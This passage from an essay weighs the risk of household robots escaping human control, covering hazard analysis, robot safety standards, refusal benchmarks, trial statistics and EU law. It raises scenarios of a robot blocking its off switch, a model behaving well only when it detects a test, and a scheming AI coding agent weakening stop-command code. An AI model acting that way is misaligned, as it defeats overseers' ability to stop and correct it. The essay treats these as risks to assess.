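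Splitting a scenario into steps can understate the risk because it gives the probability of only one route. Even if Premise 4 were false, people could build the robots themselves, and Toby Ord's account of an AI takeover does not depend on robots. If three independent routes each had a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be nearly 9 per cent.

People also tend to forget how much the early steps should change their view of the later ones. In *Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom* (2015), the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, and put his overall chance at about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination, though one result can't prove the estimate wrong. But a candidate who has survived three stages has shown he is stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance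 at the fourth should be well above 50 per cent.

Vivid detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be suspended. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than either one of them. A story in which an AI breaks into a manufacturer's server, sends every household robot a new policy and locks the doors is easier to picture than "people lose control of robots", but it is less probable because it is only one of the ways that could happen.

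Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is one of the few ways to estimate the probability of losing control, but the assessor has to supply every figure. The method is more useful for finding which step people disagree about, such as when someone will build a robot worth mass-producing.

### Hazard analysis and the standards for robots

Engineers who make ordinary products start by listing what could go wrong. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone and how likely that is, then deal with the worst combinations first. A pinched finger once a month may matter less than a scald once in ten years. They prefer to remove a hazard by changing the design, for example by fitting a valve that can't deliver scalding water. Guards and automatic stops come next, and warnings come last because people ignore them.

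*From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other AI systems with bodies, divides the field into three kinds, which developed one after another and are all still in use. Functional safety began with industrial robots and relies on hazard analysis and backup parts. Physical safety came with robots that work beside people, and limits the force and pressure they can apply. Behavioural safety is the newest and concerns what an AI-controlled robot chooses to do.

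Robot makers usually combine several protections. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares them to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. The layers protect much less if the same AI model judges whether an order is safe, watches for people and decides when the robot should stop, because one mistake by that model can weaken all three.

Four standards, at different stages, bear on robots that work around people.

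| Standard | Stage | Robots covered |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Published, due for replacement | Personal care robots |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Final draft, awaiting approval in June 2026 | Service robots for personal and commercial use |
| ISO 25785-1 | Committee draft in June 2026 | Industrial robots that have to balance |
| IEC 63682 | Draft of January 2026 | Robots for household and similar use |

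ISO's draft *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* bases its requirements on the conditions under which robots and people touch. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), the draft covers how to identify hazards and assess risks in different situations but sets no limits, proposes no test methods and has no means of enforcement. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, argues that the draft leaves out the complications of people and robots working together. BSI's *BS EN IEC 63682 Robots for household and similar use* (2026) is the draft aimed most directly at the home.

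A humanoid robot can also fall over. Aaron Prather of the standards body ASTM argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook this hazard, the emotional influence of humanlike machines and their use by untrained people. A planned ISO standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers machines that could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels. It applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it won't cover a humanoid in a home kitchen.

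Work on the ISO safety standard for humanoid robots began formally in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part, according to ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American automation association A3, expects publication around May 2028. She calls that fast for a standard, but it is slow compared with the growth in humanoid shipments.

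#### Harm that comes later

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are launching a laboratory to research the safety of physical AI, give the example of a robot that hands a knife to a toddler. The robot might move slowly, touch nobody and stay within every force limit, but the child causes an injury a few seconds later. A robot that puts the wrong pills in a weekly box would do the same kind of harm over several days.

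The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 has requirements on electrical hazards and on wrong decisions by the robot, so Alt and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact. But a laboratory can measure a force limit, whereas "don't give dangerous things to people who can't handle them" requires the robot to recognise the object, the person and what is likely to happen next. Researchers have also favoured what can be measured. Most of the 121 studies of humanoid safety reviewed by Sárosi (2025) in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* were about physical safety.

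Updates cause a different problem. *Technical gap analysis of ISO and IEC standards*, from Failure First, a website that publishes its own reports on robot safety, points out that the risk assessment behind ISO 13482 assumes that engineers can identify all the hazards during design. Suppose a maker assesses a table-clearing robot and a year later sends it a policy that can fry food. The motors, battery and force limits are the same, but the robot now carries hot oil past children. Somebody has to repeat the assessment for the new policy, and again whenever the policy changes enough to matter.

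Hazard analysis usually rates both likelihood and severity, which is difficult for loss of control. Nobody has data on the likelihood, and the severity would be far beyond anything the scale was meant for. System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a variant that *From bits to atoms* includes in its history of robot safety, is more helpful because it doesn't need probabilities. It treats accidents as failures of control. An analyst takes each command, such as "stop", and asks what would happen if nobody gave it, if someone gave it wrongly, if it came too early or too late, or if the machine carried it out for too short or too long a time. An analyst studying a household fleet would soon have to ask what happens if the stop command travels through the same software it is meant to stop. The method can be used to find such a weakness but can't be used to predict whether a robot would exploit it.

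### Whether a model recognises danger

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks test judgements about safety that limits on a robot's force do not cover. They are named after the novelist Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obey laws against harming people. Roboticists asked in 2009 about building in those laws objected that the laws were in English, which nobody could program. Language models removed that objection because they can process instructions written in English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark and a method by which AI models write rules for robots from examples of undesirable situations. When the method also revised one set of rules automatically, that set's agreement with the benchmark rose from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

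In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) built the second version from accounts of real injuries and from the operating limits of robots. They used AI to turn these into realistic pictures and videos, some of which show a safe scene becoming dangerous. One part tests whether a model recognises the risk of an injury and how severe it would be. Another tests whether the model stays within the limits of a particular robot body, such as how much that body can safely lift. A third tests whether the model detects a danger developing on video.

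*ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, reports that every leading model tested broke such limits at least 30 per cent of the time when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all more than a year old by late 2026. Google says that its July 2026 model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, follows safety instructions and notices people nearby better than its predecessor and other frontier models. Google also reports a test in which the model stopped a humanoid when someone came close and let it resume once the area was clear.

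The newest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks for help. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, says it also tests whether the model can predict if a task is possible at all, a skill that might have helped with the impossible tasks behind the Hugging Face incident. *ARC* calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it tests a model under set conditions and doesn't certify a whole robot or settle what that robot may do in a particular building. Google DeepMind doesn't claim otherwise. Its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using its robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and anything else where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone, which would seem to rule out helping an old man into his bath.

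#### Knowing about a danger and acting on it

Other benchmarks show that models often carry out dangerous instructions even when they can describe the danger. SafeAgentBench gives AI agents 750 tasks in a simulated home, 450 of them hazardous. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents refused only 5 to 10 per cent of the hazardous instructions. It describes similar results from AGENTSAFE, where even models that perceived the hazards well refused almost nothing. On IS-Bench, prompting agents to think about safety made them safer but worse at finishing tasks.

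A robot can also do exactly what someone asked and still behave dangerously in the process. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checks the recorded movements of simulated robots for excessive contact, disturbed objects, an unsteady grip and collisions between parts of the robot's own body. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of AI agents that control machines, reports that in this benchmark, policies that succeeded at tabletop tasks more than 90 per cent of the time were still unsafe in 18 to 28 per cent of their attempts. In a set of simulated kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of the successful attempts broke at least one safety rule. Some rules are stricter than a household would be, since bumping a salt shaker injures no one, but a success rate alone is still a poor measure of how safely a robot works.

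These tests took place in simulators, but Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Inspect Robots*, gave unsafe orders to six frontier language models controlling a real pair of robot arms. In one scene, the arms had a knife, a loaf and a baby doll in front of them, and a person asked the models to stab the thing that wasn't the bread. In the others, the order was to put a can of compressed air on a burner, a screwdriver in a toaster, or a lithium power bank in a pot of water. The models could refuse by ending the trial and stating their reason.

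Four of the six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused to stab the doll in most of their 20 trials. None refused any of the other orders more than once in 20. This is probably because stabbing a doll looks like violence, which developers train chatbots to avoid, while putting a power bank in a pot looks like an odd chore. With so few trials the rates are imprecise, and a model that never refused could still have a true refusal rate of up to about 14 per cent. But the difference between the doll and the other objects is far too large to be due to chance.

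A refusal test measures whether a robot will carry out a harmful instruction, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster, which is different from measuring loss of control. A robot that complies is dangerous because it obeys, while one that refuses has rightly overruled a person. Neither result shows whether the robot would stop when told to. Testing that would require interrupting robots in the middle of tasks they had good reason to finish, making the off switch easy for them to block, and counting how often they blocked it.

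Such a test would itself need safeguards. Leet and colleagues put software "guards" between the model and the arms, which can reduce or reject a movement before it happens. They cite another group that had to halt its evaluation of a policy based on GPT-6 Astra after unsafe actions damaged the hardware. Guards make testing possible, but the results then apply to the model and its guards together, and a household robot might not have the same guards.

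#### Three million clean hours

The 3/*n* rule, which gives a limit of about 3.5 per cent for GEN-1's 86 T-shirts, comes from a short calculation. If the probability of failure in each trial is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The largest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

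$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that a robot fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, a maker needs about three million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot working day and night would take 342 years. If it had one dangerous failure, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million hours.

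A fleet of ten thousand robots working eight hours a day would record three million hours in 38 days. But all those hours have to test the same policy. If the maker sent out new weights every two weeks, each version would have only 1.1 million hours behind it, enough to show fewer than 2.7 failures per million hours. The maker could argue that a small update changes little and that most of the old evidence still counts, but it can't prove that with a clean record.

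A limit of one dangerous failure per million hours may not be strict enough either. Ten million household robots working eight hours a day would run for 80 million hours daily, so a fleet at that limit would have 80 dangerous failures a day.

The rule assumes that failures are independent and that the future resembles the test. A fault that every robot will develop on a particular date would not show up in testing before then. Deliberate misbehaviour would violate the assumptions more seriously, because a system that could tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only in the test. Alt and colleagues expect this to become a problem for robots tested in simulators, because simulators look artificial. Real kitchens would be more convincing, but it would be unethical to put a toddler in one to test whether the robot hands over a knife.

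Trials without incidents provide good evidence about the risk of scalds, falls and dropped plates, and some evidence about whether a stop button works. They provide very little evidence about how a robot would behave if it one day had both a reason to resist and the ability to do so, because it may have had neither during the trials.

### Incident records

Incident databases record failures that have happened outside the laboratory. They are useful for finding kinds of failure that nobody had thought to test for, such as strangers shouting through a robot vacuum cleaner's speaker. But they are a poor guide to how often failures happen, because some, such as a robot secretly filming its owners, might never be recorded. Without a count of the robots in use and the hours they worked, an increase in reports may only reflect more robots or more press coverage.

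No household robot has ever escaped control, but this record is weaker evidence of safety than people sometimes assume. Robot vacuums have been common enough to provide a record since about 2002. If each of the 24 years since then counted as one trial without an escape, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the chance of an escape at 12.5 per cent a year. The machines in that record were also mostly vacuum cleaners, so it provides almost no evidence about humanoids that can plan.

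Near misses are more informative. Aviation authorities collect reports of aircraft that nearly collided because these are much more common than collisions and often have the same causes. The Hugging Face incident can serve the same purpose for AI agents, because investigators could see which safeguards failed, which worked, and how long people took to notice. For robots, a useful record would include every case in which a machine kept moving after someone told it to stop, whatever the cause and even if nobody was hurt.

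### Asking experts

Surveys collect the judgement of experts, but nobody can check their forecasts of an event that has never happened. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and published the answers in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Grace and colleagues asked other participants about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and the median answer was 10 per cent.

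The narrower outcome can't be more probable than the broader one. Different people answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the result looks a lot like what Tversky and Kahneman found. It suggests that a question's wording can double the answer, and that neither figure should count as a measurement.

No comparable survey seems to cover robots. Most robot forecasts are about sales, such as Morgan Stanley's projection of a billion humanoids by 2050, or about when robots will be useful in daily life. Cotra's and Lee's estimates come closest, but they are about when AI could do without human labour, not whether it would escape control. Any percentage quoted for robots escaping control is therefore probably a forecast about AI in general or a personal guess.

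The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives their collective judgement of the risk, but no percentage. It counts control as lost only if people have no clear way to regain it. As of its publication in February, the experts judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause such a loss but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without supervision. They also noted that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

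The Hugging Face incident five months later strengthens the experts' point about improving abilities but doesn't overturn their main judgement. They were writing about general-purpose AI, so their conclusion applies to a household robot mainly through the model that plans its actions.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms. The writer starts with one claim, splits it into smaller claims that would together establish it, and supports each with tests, calculations or design documents.

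For a household robot, the main claim might be that a person in the room can always stop it within two seconds. That would depend on four other claims: the switch cuts power to the motors through its own circuit, the robot can't reach or cover the switch, no update can disable the switch, and the robot doesn't crush anyone when it goes limp. An engineer can check the first by inspecting the wiring. Supporting the second requires measuring the robot's arms, and may require adding a second switch on the wall. Listing the claims separately lets a reader who doubts the main one see which part to dispute.

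This makes safety cases better suited to loss of control than clean trials are. The argument can rest on what the robot is unable to do, whatever it might be trying to do. If a robot can't reach its own switch, the switch can work even if the robot has bad motives. But the argument no longer holds if the robot gains the ability it lacked, which can happen through a longer arm, a new tool, access to the company's servers, or an update that makes it better at persuading people to leave it switched on.

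*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) uses a fictional company, RobotCorp, to show how an AI that writes robots' software might introduce danger. RobotCorp makes robots that operate around people in car factories and laboratories. It has an adequate safety case for software written by humans, but its chief executive now wants an AI coding agent to write some of it. The safety team must now consider that the agent might make mistakes or scheme, meaning secretly pursue its own aims. The company requires a very low risk of physical harm and wants any losses from faulty code to stay below $10 million.

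In that scenario the robots may be no cleverer than before. A scheming agent could weaken the code that handles the stop command, and the robots would then ignore the command without having any motives of their own. A safety case limited to the robot's policy would not cover this, so the team also has to look at who or what wrote the rest of the software.

The main weakness of safety cases is that the company that wants to sell the robot usually writes them. A long document full of true claims can still omit how the system will fail. Independent reviewers help if they have access to the evidence and the power to reject the safety case.

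### What the law requires at the end of 2026

Standards aren't laws, but Franklin told ZDNet Korea that companies have little choice about following them once customers or regulators ask for certification. The European Union has gone furthest in turning such expectations into legal duties, though most of those duties don't apply yet.

| EU law | Date | Main duties for a robot's maker |
|---|---|---|
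| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 | Report security flaws that attackers are using, and severe security incidents |
| Cyber Resilience Act | 11 December 2027 | Design products securely and repair flaws throughout a stated support period |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | Assess risks, including those from software and self-changing behaviour, before sale |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Manage risks, keep records, and provide for human oversight |

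The reporting duty is the only one of these already in force. A maker must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw in its product. At this stage, the duty sets no fixed deadline for repairing the flaw.

The Machinery Regulation, which replaces a directive from 2006, comes closest to the subject of premise 5. It applies two requirements to machines that work with some autonomy and whose behaviour changes through learning: people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe, and the machine must not act outside its defined task and space. The regulation doesn't say how a maker should prove that a robot controlled by a policy with billions of weights will accept correction. It also excludes many electrical household appliances, which have their own rules, so lawyers may dispute whether it covers a humanoid robot that washes dishes.

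It gives the manufacturer's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a machine after sale, physically or through software. But a modification counts only if the original maker didn't foresee or plan it. A maker that planned regular updates from the start may be able to release a new policy without a completely new assessment, if the first assessment covered what the updates could do.

Once the EU's official journal cites a standard, a maker that follows it can generally presume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISS, the Serbian standards institute, lists the new ISO 13482 under both the old directive and the new regulation, but its entry doesn't mark the standard as cited under either.

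The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that amendments had postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to new dates, the later of which applies to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The Act's requirements include that the people overseeing a high-risk system can bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar. Alt and colleagues say that the Act classes most advanced physical AI as high-risk, but that there are no good technical solutions yet for the oversight, monitoring and robustness it requires.

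The United States has no coherent set of rules for humanoids in the home, according to a product liability lawyer writing for Mondaq. A person injured by a robot can sue over a defective design, a manufacturing fault or a failure to warn. A design claim is awkward when the robot's policy changes after sale, because the court has to decide which version counts as the design. Lawyers would need the robot's records and the exact model it was running when the injury happened. Failure to warn may be the easiest claim to bring. The lawyer puts NEO's autonomy at roughly 60 to 70 per cent and asks whether buyers are adequately warned that its remote operators can see into their homes.

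Lawsuits come after an injury and depend on finding someone to blame. The risk of having to pay damages gives robot makers a reason to prevent scalds and falls, but much less reason to prevent a disaster that would cost several times what the company is worth, because a company can't lose more than it has.

China has moved faster on humanoids. *Standards and Regulations*, from the trade website Robot Today, describes it as the only jurisdiction with a complete national standard for them. It says that China certifies the robot's intelligence, while North American practice is to certify the workplace where the robot is installed. Certifying the robot makes more sense for a machine that moves from room to room and takes on new tasks, but it relies more on tests of judgement, with all their limits. The standard also does not seem to have settled what robots may do in people's homes. In July 2026,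 China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* reported that Chinese experts and regulators were still asking for clear ethical limits on humanoids sold as emotional companions.
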